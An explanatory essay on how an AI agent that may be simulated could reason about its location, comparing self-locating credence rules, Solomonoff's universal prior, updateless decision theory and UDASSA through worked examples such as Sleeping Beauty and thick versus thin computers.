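# How an AI Agent Should Reason When It May Be in a Simulation: Complexity Priors and Updateless Decision Theory

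## Credences, priors and policies for an agent with copies

An AI agent takes in data and returns actions, and the data can come from a real environment or a computer simulation. If the data would be exactly the same in both cases, the agent cannot tell from its observations which environment it is in. There are two main proposals for how the agent should reason. In the first, the agent assigns a probability to each location it might occupy, and in one version that probability falls as the description of the location gets longer. This proposal draws on philosophical work on beliefs about one's own place in the world, and on algorithmic information theory, which measures data by the length of the programs that produce it. In the second, updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent looks for the rule of behaviour that does best across all the locations together and follows it without settling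 where it is. UDT came out of discussions on the web forum LessWrong, beginning in 2009.

The simplest useful case has one *base environment*, meaning an environment that no one is simulating. It contains the agent and a *simulator*, who runs N simulations, each containing the same agent. Each run of the agent at one place and time is an *instance*, so there are N + 1 instances. They all run the same program and receive the same observation, so they all make the same choice between acting and waiting. Let N be 99. Acting in the base environment gains 10 units of whatever the agent values, and acting in a simulation loses 1 unit. Waiting changes nothing.

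A simple head count gives the agent a 99 in 100 chance of being simulated. To decide what to do on this observation, the agent also needs to know the *stakes*, that is, how much of what it values depends on its choice at each instance. With the stakes above, acting yields 10 − 99 = −89 in total, so the agent should wait. If the agent cared nothing for what happens inside simulations, acting would yield +10 and it should act, even though it would still be 99 per cent confident that it is in a simulation.

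### Self-locating credence

An agent in this case may know every fact about the world, including how many simulations there are and what happens in each, and still not know which instance it is. Its *self-locating credence* is the probability it gives to being a particular instance. The philosopher David Lewis illustrated this kind of ignorance with two gods, one on the tallest mountain and one on the coldest, who know every truth about their world but not which god they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains that Lewis's remedy was to spread credence over *centred worlds*, which are possible worlds with a marked individual and time. The usual rule for learning from evidence, conditionalisation, then has to be modified, because an agent that follows it can never stop being certain of something. Someone who is certain at half past eleven that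 it is not yet noon should no longer be certain of that at noon.

The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) introduced to philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

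One answer is 1/2, because Beauty knew that she would wake at least once, so waking teaches her nothing about the coin. Elga argues for 1/3, in two steps. If Beauty learned that the coin had fallen tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday deserve equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should give heads and tails equal credence, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin after the Monday waking, and a fair coin not yet tossed has an even chance of heads. Heads-Monday, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday are therefore all equally likely. Elga accepts the odd consequence that Beauty moves from 1/2 to 1/3 without receiving any evidence that rules out a possible world. Her location in time now bears on the coin toss, which it did not the evening before.

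Each answer comes from a general rule. The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) keeps each world's prior probability and divides it among the instances there. The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) weights each world's prior probability by the number of instances there that have the agent's evidence. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) shows that SSA gives heads 1/2 and each of the two tails wakings 1/4, while SIA gives all three wakings 1/3. Both rules have problems even in this small example. An SSA follower who learns that it is Monday, for instance, must raise her credence in heads to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Repeating the experiment does not settle the dispute, because heads makes up a third of the wakings but half of the trials, and the two sides disagree about which to count.

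The gap between the rules grows with the number of copies. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one in ten chance that the simulator runs the 99 simulations, and that otherwise only the base environment exists. Under SSA, its credence in being simulated is 0.1 × 99/100, or about 10 per cent. Under SIA, with the same prior and evidence, each of the 99 simulated instances has a weight of 0.1 out of a total of 10.9, so the credence is about 91 per cent.

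Larger cases have not settled the choice. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) points out that SIA leads to apparently absurd results in the Presumptuous Philosopher problem, where a philosopher is nearly certain of whichever cosmological theory contains more observers, before any experiment compares the theories. But without SIA, Neal finds it difficult to refute the Doomsday Argument, which infers from our early place in the sequence of humans that few will come after us.

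The best-known application of self-locating credence to simulations avoids much of this dispute because it starts from a known proportion. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) defines f as the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach a "posthuman" stage, at which they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, and n as the average number of such simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs. If simulated histories hold as many people as real ones, the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is fn/(fn + 1). With f at one in a thousand and n at a million, the fraction is 1000/1001. Because a posthuman civilisation could run an enormous number of simulations, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must hold: almost no civilisations reach the stage, almost none of those that do are interested in running ancestor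 simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. He gets from proportions to credences with a "bland indifference principle", under which someone who knows that a fraction x of such observers are simulated, and has no information about which group they belong to, should have credence x that they are simulated.

The last step has drawn objections. Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* argues that an agent with particular information bearing on whether it has some property should base its credence on that information, not on general facts about how many agents have the property. This objection is strongest against the looser form of the argument, in which simulated and real people have different experiences and each might have clues to their own case. The agent with 99 simulated copies falls under the stricter form, which Bostrom treats as the easier one because all the minds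 have exactly the same information. Thomas's *Simulation Expectation* (2021) gives a new argument that we are probably simulated, but rejects the common view that finding many simulations, or running them ourselves, must raise the odds. Bostrom also offers a betting argument: if everybody bets on being simulated when nearly everybody is, nearly everybody wins. That argument holds for bets of equal size, but it gives little guidance on a choice like the one above, where the single base instance has ten times as much at stake as any simulated one.

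### Program length and the universal prior

Bostrom's counting gives each instance in a world the same share. A *complexity prior*, which gives less probability to hypotheses whose shortest descriptions are longer, can give instances different shares. It can also give different probabilities to two worlds that an agent might otherwise treat as equally likely. Descriptions are defined exactly by fixing a *universal machine* U, a computer that can imitate any other computer given a suitable program. Programs and outputs are strings of bits, and the length ℓ(p) of a program p is its number of bits. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because no program much shorter than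 the full list of tosses prints them.

The *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, takes account of every program that produces the data and not only the shortest:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p that make U output a string beginning with x.

The sum includes each program only up to the point where U has read enough to print x, so no program in it is the beginning of another. If U reads a tape of fair coin flips, a given program of length ℓ appears at the start of the tape with probability 2^(−ℓ), and M(x) is the probability that the output starts with x. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. M is not strictly a probability distribution, because some programs stop producing output and their share of the probability is lost, but rescaling makes it one.

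The definition depends on the universal machine U. A program for one universal machine will run on another if it is preceded by an interpreter, whose length does not depend on the data. The complexities on two machines therefore satisfy |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c, where c depends on the machines but not on x. This constant hardly matters for long strings, and the predictions of universal priors on different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate. But an agent with copies may need to compare two hypotheses whose complexities differ by only a few bits, and c can easily be larger than that. More data will also not help the agent tell one location from another as long as every instance keeps receiving the same data.

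No algorithm can compute M. Finding the shortest program for x requires running the candidates, and there is no general method for telling whether a short candidate that is still running will ever print x. One can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x, but there is no general way to tell how much weight is still missing. Replacing M with a computable prior creates a different problem, because every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. One can build such a sequence by choosing at each step a bit to which the measure assigns probability 1/2 or less. Two computable substitutes for M may rule out different sequences, and their predictions may then never converge. An AI system could only use a computable prior, so its prior will reflect somebody's choice of machine and approximation.

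M matters for questions of location because a program can produce an agent's observations in two stages. It first generates a whole world from its laws and starting conditions, then finds the agent and outputs what the agent sees. The part of the program that specifies where to look is the *pointer*. A location with a long pointer gets little weight, even in a simple world.

### Choosing a policy

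*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) presents UDT as an algorithm for an AI that has access to its own source code, S. The AI's memories and sensory data are recorded as a string of bits, X. A possible world is a program that may call S with input X, perhaps at several places in its run, and all those calls return the same output. The agent therefore considers each possible output, works out how every world program it cares about would run if S returned that output on X, and picks the output with the highest expected utility. A contributor to the same forum, quoted in the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010), summed up the attitude as "You're all your copies at once." Simulations need no special treatment, because a simulated instance is one more place where the program calls S.

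Wei Dai soon changed the object of choice from single outputs to policies. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does on each possible observation, at every instance that has it. The LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* page shows why the change was necessary. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that optimises each answer separately may take the $10 because it expects its counterpart to do so. One that compares whole policies sees that "$20 either way" is best. In the later version, then, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

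EU(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π), summed over all worlds w.

Here P(w) is the prior probability of world w, and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if every instance there follows π. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives a slightly more general formula, in which the agent can also be uncertain how a known program will run. Neither formula refers to what the agent has observed. The agent uses its observation only at the end, to look up what the policy prescribes. The chosen policy is the *ex ante optimal policy*, the one the agent would have chosen before finding itself in the situation.

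The two older theories condition on the agent's observation o. An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) takes the action a with the highest E[U | a, o], so it counts everything its act is evidence for, including what its copies do. An agent that follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) maximises E[U | do(a), o], where "do" marks the act as an intervention, so it counts only what the act causes. In many ordinary problems, both theories give the same answers as UDT. In Wei Dai's example, someone draws balls one by one from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states its probability of red, and it receives a logarithmic score. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is the same answer that conditioning gives.

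When an agent has copies, its choices depend on both its decision theory and its credence rule. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a ticket that pays 1 after tails and nothing after heads, and that she wants the largest total winnings over the whole experiment. If she buys at price x, she loses x after heads and gains 2(1 − x) after tails, because she then buys twice. The expected value of this policy is 1 − 3x/2, so she should buy at any price below 2/3. The table compares this policy with what she does if she first forms a credence.

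| Credence in tails on waking | Decision theory | Buys if the price is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (SSA) | CDT | 1/2 |
| 1/2 (SSA) | EDT | 2/3 |
| 2/3 (SIA) | CDT | 2/3 |
| 2/3 (SIA) | EDT | 4/5 |
| none needed | UDT | 2/3 |

The calculation must count the second waking after tails exactly once. SIA counts it in the credence, and EDT counts it in the payoff, because buying now is evidence that Beauty also buys on the other day. SIA with EDT therefore counts it twice, and Beauty would buy at a price of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.125 per experiment. SSA with CDT leaves it out. Armstrong notes that an evidential agent with SSA usually makes the same decisions as a causal agent with SIA, and concludes that one cannot infer either someone's credence or their decision theory from their behaviour.

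Counting copies twice can have much worse results than this. In one example in *SUDT*, a simplified formal version of UDT, an experimenter makes a million copies of an agent and tosses a coin that has a one in a thousand chance of landing heads. After heads, all the copies are in green rooms. After tails, one copy is in a green room and the rest are in red ones. The copies in green rooms name a side of the coin, and if they are wrong, the experimenter destroys the world. A copy that conditions on seeing green gets odds of about a thousand to one for heads under both SSA and SIA, because there are a million copies whichever way the coin lands. If it then treats itself as fully responsible for the outcome, it says heads, and the experimenter destroys the world in 999 tosses out of 1,000. The best policy is to say tails. One reader of the post objected that conditioning is not to blame, because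 each copy bears only a small part of the responsibility for a joint decision. Dividing the weight of the heads case by the million copies who share the decision there does give the answer "tails". This repair is sensible, but the agent needs to know what number to divide by, and the policy calculation supplies that without a separate rule.

UDT needs a utility function over whole worlds that specifies how much each copy's outcomes matter, a detail that the other theories can leave vague and that Armstrong emphasizes. If Beauty values her copies' average winnings rather than their total, the value of buying is ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x, so she will pay at most 1/2, the same price as under SSA with CDT. Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for such problems. It seems safer to draw the weaker conclusion that a betting price reveals a credence only when we know how much the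 bettor cares about her copies. Selfish agents are a difficulty for UDT. Wei Dai observes in the comments on *SUDT* that if we copy a UDT agent, both copies care equally about copy 1, whereas each copy of an ordinary selfish human would care more about itself. He leaves open whether the selfishness or the theory should change.

### A prior over worlds and weights within them

It would be a mistake to conclude that UDT does without probabilities. Go back to the agent that can act or wait, and let it be unsure whether the simulations exist:

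- World A has only the base environment, and acting yields +10.
- World B has the base environment and 99 simulations, and acting yields 10 − 99 = −89.

If p is the prior probability of World A, acting is the better policy when 10p > 89(1 − p), that is, when p exceeds about 0.9. Comparing policies does not determine p, but the agent can take it from the universal prior. As cousin_it remarks, this prior is not part of UDT itself, which works with any prior. If these are the only two worlds and the shortest description of B is k bits longer than that of A, p is 1/(1 + 2^(−k)), and the agent should act once k reaches 4. Four bits is a very small difference, and using a different universal machine could add or remove it.

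An agent that reasons with credences can reach the same decision. Under SIA, it gives the single instance in World A a weight of p and each of the 100 instances in World B a weight of 1 − p. If it then follows CDT, it compares 10p with 89(1 − p), as before. A complexity prior can therefore provide the probabilities of worlds while UDT provides the decision rule.

The disagreement is about the figure of −89, which assumes that a unit lost in a simulation counts as much as a unit gained in the base environment. Suppose instead that the agent weights instances by the length of their pointers, and that each simulated instance takes 5 more bits to locate than the base instance. Each simulated instance then has 1/32 of the base instance's weight, and the value of acting in World B becomes 10 − 99/32, or about +6.9. Acting is now better in both worlds, so the choice no longer depends on p.

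One can read these weights as credences. The agent in World B would then be about 76 per cent confident that it is simulated, whereas counting every instance equally would make it 99 per cent confident. UDASSA reads the weights this way. It weighs each moment of experience by the universal prior and has the agent reason as if its own moment were drawn at random from that distribution. Wei Dai gave up UDASSA over a puzzle about a copied prisoner. One can instead put the weights into the utility function and leave UDT unchanged. The weights are then a *measure of care*, meaning how much the agent cares about what happens at each instance. Both readings lead to the same choice between acting and waiting, but evidence can affect the weights differently. An instance that learns for certain that it is simulated must drop its credence in being the base instance to zero, but it may go on caring about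 the base environment as much as before, and may still choose partly on the basis of what the simulator there will do with the result.

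## Identical simulations run on different computers

The last calculation assumed that a simulated instance takes 5 more bits to locate than the base instance. UDASSA is an attempt to derive such figures. In 2011 Paul Christiano applied it to a case where the number of instances is unclear. A computer two atoms thick runs a simulation of a mind. Someone then cuts it lengthwise into two computers, each one atom thick, and both keep running the simulation independently. The question is whether the thick computer counted for as much as the two thin ones do together.

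Suppose a computer running a simulation is cut into two layers, each of which keeps running it. If the computer counted for as much before the cut as the two layers do afterward, some simulations count for more than others even though they run the same program, and we need a way to compare pieces of hardware. If it did not, cutting the computer has moral significance in itself. Christiano thought this second option was worse, and he could find no good account of when the change happens. Each layer might have been able to run by itself before the cut, and then it is hard to see why physical contact should matter. Two separate computers might also check each other at intervals and destroy themselves if they disagree, and it is unclear whether the checking turns two minds back into one.

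### World programs and pointers

Wei Dai proposed the idea behind UDASSA on his mailing list in the late 1990s. Finney (2005) gave the approach its name in *UD + ASSA*, a reply to a list member who had asked people to summarise their favourite theories of a reality in which everything possible exists. "UD" stands for the universal distribution, another name for the universal prior, and "ASSA" for the absolute self-selection assumption, under which your present moment of experience counts as a random draw. A moment here is a stretch of experience too short to contain any perceptible change.

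Finney imagines infinitely many universal machines running all possible programs. The measure of a pattern of information is the fraction of the machines that output it, so even exact copies count. He strongly suspects that most of the measure of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that produces a universe and one that selects an observer in it, because a program that listed everything about the observer directly would be far longer. He links measure to experience less rigorously. In his later *Summary of UDASSA*, he writes that "You are more likely to be a high measure information object", and concedes that this seems to allow you to be a table or the number 3. He responds by comparing only objects whose nature and complexity resemble our own.

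If the world program has W bits and the pointer has L bits, the whole program contributes 2^(−(W + L)) to the weight of the experience it outputs. Identical instances have the same experience, so the programs that point to them all output the same string. The agent's credence in being one particular instance is the share of that string's total weight that comes from programs pointing to that instance.

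Suppose it takes L bits to point to a single layer of atoms that runs the simulation. A computer one atom thick then has a weight of 2^(−(W + L)). A computer two atoms thick has two such layers, and a pointer to either one produces the experience, so its weight is 2 × 2^(−(W + L)), or 2^(−(W + L − 1)). The factor of two is approximate because the pointers to the two layers may differ slightly in length. Cutting the thicker computer into two separate layers preserves both pointers, so the total weight stays the same and nobody has to decide when one mind became two. A mind that knows it is running on one computer of each thickness should be 2/3 confident that it is on the thicker one.

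Wei Dai, who was then undecided between UDASSA and treating the weights as a measure of care, objected to this result. Suppose you are a simulation on the thick computer, and its operator lets you choose between moving to a thin computer and a coin toss that decides whether the simulation stops. Both options halve your expected weight. UDASSA therefore seems to imply that you should be indifferent between a move you would never notice and a 50% chance of being switched off.

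The result also depends on how the pointer works. Under the universal prior, a pointer can be any program that gets from the world to the experience, so it need not pick out layers of atoms. One pointer finds the computer at an early time and follows it from there. Removing a layer then hardly changes the pointer's length, but cutting the computer in two adds a bit to say which half to follow. Another pointer searches the world for the pattern of the computation and stops at the first match, however thick it is. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who examined UDASSA at length in 2021, asks why a pointer should not choose among whole computers. The table gives the weights under each kind of pointer, relative to a weight of 1 for a thin computer.

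| What the pointer does | Thin computer | Thick computer | Both halves together after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out one layer of atoms | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Finds the computer early and follows it | 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Searches for the pattern of the computation | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| Numbers the separate computers and picks one | 1 | 1 | about 2 |

The first row gives Christiano's answer. In the last row, cutting the computer doubles the weight, which is the option he wanted to avoid. UDASSA resolves his dilemma only for someone who knows which kind of pointer is shortest.

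### A thousand simulations at one address

The same arithmetic applies to whether an agent is simulated at all. Suppose the world program takes 300 bits and the pointer to the base instance takes 40 bits, so the base instance has a weight of 2^(−340). The same 300-bit program also generates 1,024 simulations of the agent within that world.

If all 1,024 simulations run in one building, a 40-bit address specifies the building and a 10-bit index specifies the simulation. Each simulated instance then has a 50-bit pointer and a weight of 2^(−350). Together they have a weight of 1,024 × 2^(−350) = 2^(−340), the same as the base instance, so the agent's credence in being simulated is 1/2. If the simulations are instead scattered around the world, each with its own 40-bit address, then each has the same weight as the base instance, and the credence is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent.

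In general, if n simulated instances each have a pointer d bits longer than the base instance's, then

credence in being simulated = n / (n + 2^d).

The 300 bits cancel because every instance is in the same world. Counting every instance equally would give a credence of 1,024/1,025 in both cases, but under UDASSA the length of the addresses matters as much as the number of copies. Adding simulations raises the credence only if their addresses do not lengthen to match. For example, doubling the number of simulations in the building, with an index one bit longer, leaves the credence at 1/2. If pointers are coordinates, the two cases differ in how much space the simulations occupy. Forty bits locate a region as large as the base instance, and the simulations fit into one such region in one case and fill 1,024 of them in the other. The thick and thin computers also differ in size.

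Reading a mind from a computer may also take a longer program than reading it from a brain, because the program must first decode the simulation. If decoding adds another 10 bits, the credence drops to 1/1,025 for the simulations in the building and to 1/2 for the scattered ones. If it adds a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits), nobody could build enough simulations to offset the extra length.

The addresses also affect the comparison between worlds. Suppose a second world, also with a 300-bit program, contains the base instance and no simulations. If the two worlds have equal priors, SIA, which weights worlds by how many instances they contain, makes the agent 1,025/1,026 confident that it is in the world with simulations. UDASSA gives the same credence if each simulation has its own address. If the simulations share one address, their world has only twice the weight of the other, so the credence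 is 2/3. If we assume that all the pointers and world programs have the same length in the Sleeping Beauty problem, UDASSA gives each of the three possible wakings a probability of 1/3, as SIA does.

Unequal weights have a clear advantage if an infinite universe contains infinitely many instances of the agent, because equal credences could not add up to 1. No pointer is the beginning of another, so the weights 2^(−L) of all the pointers in a world add up to at most 1, however many instances there are. For the same reason, at most 2^40 instances can have their own 40-bit pointers. Christiano saw this as a main attraction of the approach. It may also help with Boltzmann brains, which form by chance in a vast universe, have a moment of experience exactly like yours, and disintegrate. They could greatly outnumber ordinary brains, but a particular one may take a very long pointer to find and so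 get little weight. Carlsmith compares them to copies of *Hamlet* in a library of all possible books. If another copy stands on a pedestal outside, "the book on the pedestal" is a much shorter description than any shelf number.

### The choice of machine

The lengths in this example don't come from an actual universal machine. A machine with a built-in instruction that shortens the building's address by 10 bits would raise the credence in being simulated from 1/2 to 1,024/1,025, while one that shortens the base instance's pointer by 10 bits would lower it to 1/1,025. Both changes are consistent with the theorem that complexities on two machines differ by at most a constant, which also allows constants of hundreds of bits.

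Changing the machine does little harm to predictions made from a lot of data. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that this is not guaranteed for an agent that acts. They study AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which weights all computable environments by a universal prior and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward.

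Leike and Hutter's first construction is for an agent that cares about only m steps. It is a machine that reads the first m bits of each program, uses them to scramble the agent's m actions, and passes the scrambled actions to an ordinary universal machine. All the scrambling strings are equally likely, so what the agent receives does not depend on what it does, and every policy is optimal. They themselves call this machine unnatural, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and has to be built for a particular m.

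The second construction, the dogmatic prior, works for any computable policy. It assigns a high weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the agent departs from it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. With the construction's parameter set to 0.1, the agent gives this threatening environment a weight of 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent, so departing from the policy is worth at most about 0.09. The agent will therefore follow the policy whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. It never learns that the threat is empty, because the threatening environment looks the same as the normal one as long as the agent obeys.

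AIXI is outside the environments it considers and has no copies to locate, so these theorems do not directly apply to UDASSA. But an agent with identical instances has the same problem, because the instances share their observations, which therefore cannot correct the agent's starting weights. The particular examples support only limited conclusions, since they rely on machines designed to produce bad behaviour. They do show that a universal prior need not be sensible, and nobody has found a generally accepted criterion for which machines are natural.

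### Conspicuous places and long computations

If instances with shorter addresses get more weight, an instance gets more weight when its location is easy to describe. A reader asked Christiano whether living near a supermassive black hole would therefore make an experience more probable. He replied that the theory predicts many artefacts of this kind, but he doubted this example because describing a supermassive black hole is fairly complicated. A landmark that was very easy to specify would have this effect.

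In Carlsmith's version, identical people wake in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000,000, and the pointer to each person is the room number in binary. On the machine he uses, programs are strings of three equally likely symbols (0, 1 and a blank that marks the end), so each extra digit divides the weight by 3. The number 10 has four binary digits (1010) and the number 1 has one, so the person in room 1 has 27 times the weight of the person in room 10, although nothing else distinguishes them. Carlsmith acknowledges that room numbers are unlikely to give the shortest pointers in a real case. Some property must give them, though, and it could be as irrelevant as a large sign next to the computer. A simulator who knew the property could use it to raise the weight of its simulations.

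One might try to restrain the prior by penalizing running time as well as length. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a *speed prior* in 2002. A simple version gives an ℓ-bit program that runs for t steps the weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as one more bit would. Suppose the world program must run 1,024 times as long to reach the simulations as to reach the base instance. The longer running time is equivalent to adding 10 bits to every simulated instance, and the credence in being simulated becomes 1/1,025 if the simulations share an address and 1/2 if they do not.

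A speed prior also changes the ranking of worlds, and not obviously for the better. If computing the whole universe up to the base instance takes 2^200 steps, and the program and pointer have 340 bits, the weight is 2^(−540). A cruder program that computes only the agent's immediate surroundings might need 100 more bits but only 2^80 steps, giving it a weight of 2^(−520), about a million times that of the full universe. The agent would then be nearly certain that it lives in a small world with little beyond what it can see, which many people would find as strange as living in a simulation.

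Running time affects which simulations people will choose to run, because they have to pay for the computers. Carlsmith uses this point to argue against the idea that the universal prior suits a reality full of simulations inside simulations, since simulators care about cost and purpose, and program length reflects both poorly. This is a reason to estimate costs and motives when forecasting how many simulations there will be, but it does not show that a slow computation makes the mind inside it less likely to be yours.

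### How much can anyone know about the pointers?

Carlsmith is open to the universal prior as a model of ideal reasoning, but doubts that it helps much with questions about who or where one is. His doubts begin with the two-part program. Even if the shortest program for your experience generates a world and then extracts you from it, it may not have separate code for the world and the pointer. For example, a program might reuse the code for the world as a coordinate within it, so that locating whatever is at that coordinate takes unusually few extra bits. The calculation with 300 and 40 bits would then be invalid, since it treats the two lengths as independent. Christiano told Carlsmith that he does not accept the two-part assumption in any straightforward sense.

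Even granting the assumption, one still has to find the shortest pointer. Carlsmith describes a coin toss that creates ten identical people after heads and ninety after tails, in rooms with different numbers, hats and singing pigeons. Under SIA, the chance of heads is 1/10, and under SSA it is 1/2 if these are the only people. Under the universal prior, the answer depends on whether the shortest pointer on the chosen machine uses the numbers, the hats, the pigeons or something nobody has thought of. The pointer could even be a program that picks at random from all the people in the world, which would give results like those of SSA. Without knowing the shortest pointer, one can treat the ten people alike, but this is a guess about what the prior implies, and it doesn't help compare ten people with ninety.

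He also wonders why a short pointer would pick out a mind at all. A quark seems much easier to specify in the language of physics than an observer's experience. He admits that other theories of self-location do not explain this either, but they do not claim to derive credences from description length.

Carlsmith grants that unequal weights may be unavoidable with infinitely many instances, and that UDASSA could help when it is unclear how to count observers. The thick computer is such a case. Vagueness about when one mind becomes two troubles him less than it does Christiano, since philosophers tolerate vagueness about many things that matter. He advises against important decisions that depend on UDASSA and seem bad by common-sense standards. Christiano had called UDASSA the only framework he would feel comfortable using for a real decision, though he also listed serious shortcomings. Carlsmith's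 position is the better one in practice, because an error of 10 bits in the example above moves the credence from 1/2 to nearly 0 or nearly 1, and nobody has a method for estimating pointer lengths to within 10 bits.

### Other ways to weigh identical instances

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, offers formulas meant for the simulation argument and for puzzles about teleportation and uploading. He starts from mind-states, which are snapshots of everything going on in a brain, and assumes that physics is deterministic. If φ is the complete physical history of the universe, the prior probability of a mind-state a is roughly proportional to

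M(φ) · m(a | φ).

The first factor is the universal prior's weight for the history. The second is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that extract a from the history, so it plays the same role as the pointers. For a world with simulations, the formula compares the programs that reach a through the base instance with those that reach it through a simulation, as in the calculation above.

Leuenberger also derives that an agent in mind-state a should weight the utility of another mind-state b by 2^(−K(b | a)), where K(b | a) is the length of the shortest program that turns a into b. A mind-state that takes 10 more bits to reach therefore counts for about a thousandth as much. Two identical instances are in the same mind-state, so the formula gives them equal weight. Both results hold only up to constant factors, which limits their use here. The difference between a credence of 1/2 and one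 of 1,024/1,025 came from a factor of 1,024, and an unknown constant could easily be that large.

In *Algorithmic idealism* (2025), the physicist Markus Müller uses the same mathematics to reach the opposite of Finney's view about copies. He holds that an agent at a given moment is an abstract pattern, its *self state*, and has no location in a world. Brains and computers can realise the pattern, but it makes no sense for the agent to ask which of them it is. It can ask which self state comes next, and the answer is whatever a universal method of induction would predict from the present one. In Müller's simplest model, a self state is a string of bits x, and the next one adds a bit b with probability M(b | x). This probability does not depend on how many computers run x or how thick they are.

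Müller therefore rejects the step from "most minds like mine are simulated" to "I am probably simulated". He does not conclude that you are in base reality either, because a perfectly isolated simulation and the world it simulates describe your situation equally well. Whether you are simulated is a meaningful question only if something outside could affect your world, for instance if the simulator might suddenly make the Moon disappear. By induction from an orderly past, this is unlikely, however many simulators plan to do it. It also follows that switching off an isolated simulation does its inhabitants essentially no harm, since the pattern and its likely continuation do not depend on the hardware.

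Because the results depend on the choice of universal machine, Müller accepts a prediction of the simplest model only if it holds on every universal machine. This rule is principled, but it gives no answer to an agent that has to weigh two addresses a few bits apart. The model is also preliminary, and Müller says the conclusion about simulations still needs a rigorous proof similar to one he has given for Boltzmann brains.

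Müller's rule also creates a difficulty for an agent that has to act. Suppose all 1,024 simulators intervene a minute from now. An agent that follows the rule predicts an uneventful minute, and this prediction fails in 1,024 of the 1,025 places where it is made. Müller would say that those continuations are improbable from the agent's own point of view. But anyone, including the agent, who cares what happens on those 1,024 computers has reason to want a different policy.

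In the 2026 draft *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues examine the principle that all centres in the same world deserve equal prior probability. A centre is a person at a time in a world and corresponds to an instance. The paper argues that the principle invites scepticism. If science supports a theory on which most centres with your evidence are simulations or Boltzmann brains, the principle implies that you must either reject the theory despite the evidence or conclude that you are massively deceived. The paper adds that if engineers were close to being able to keep deceived brains in vats, a believer in the principle who wanted to avoid scepticism would have to be confident that the technology would fail.

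They consider instead a bias against deceived centres, which multiplies the probability of each one by a discount factor such as 0.1. In one test case, an undeceived person lives in a green room on Monday and then dies, and someone tosses a fair coin. After heads, a deceived person appears on Tuesday in a white room under green light. After tails, an undeceived person appears on Tuesday in a green room. The coin has not been tossed on Monday, so the credence in heads given that it is Monday should be 1/2. But if one applies the discount and then rescales each world's probabilities to their original total, as SSA would, that credence becomes 20/31. A rule modelled on SIA avoids this by assigning the lost probability to the possibility that one does not exist.

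Dogramaci and colleagues find that bias still causes problems. Suppose you are about to open your eyes and know you will see a red wall, but there is a tiny chance that trick lighting produces the colour. If the lighting is a trick, opening your eyes would put you among the deceived, so the discount applies once you look, and your credence in a trick falls. You know this in advance, so you could make yourself more confident that the lighting is normal just by looking. They also see no way to define "deceived" that avoids circularity and gives the right verdicts. They do not take a side between indifference and bias.

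They write that the existing rules for self-locating evidence all presuppose indifference. UDASSA, which was developed outside the philosophy journals, is an exception. It is biased against long addresses, whether or not deception is involved. In the building with 1,024 simulations, each simulated instance has a discount factor of 1/1,024. UDASSA does not rescale the weights within each world, so it resembles the rule modelled on SIA and can assign future coin tosses probabilities that match their chances. It is still vulnerable to the other problem.

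### Betting on a computer that may get thinner

Suppose an agent runs on the thick computer, and its keeper tosses a fair coin at noon. If it lands heads, the keeper removes one of the computer's layers of atoms; otherwise, the keeper does nothing. The agent has a clock but notices no difference between the two outcomes. If the agent uses pointers to layers of atoms, it gives heads and tails equal credence before noon, because the computer is thick in both cases. After noon, the tails instance has twice the weight of the heads instance, so the agent's credence in tails is 2/3. The agent has learned only the time, and it knew beforehand that its credence would change.

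Someone can make money from this. At eleven o'clock the agent is willing to sell, for 0.52, a ticket that pays 1 after tails. At one o'clock it is willing to buy the ticket back for 0.65, so it loses 0.13 whichever way the coin lands. An agent that follows UDT and values money equally in both cases evaluates the two trades as parts of one policy. It sells the ticket, which gains 0.02 on average, and does not buy it back.

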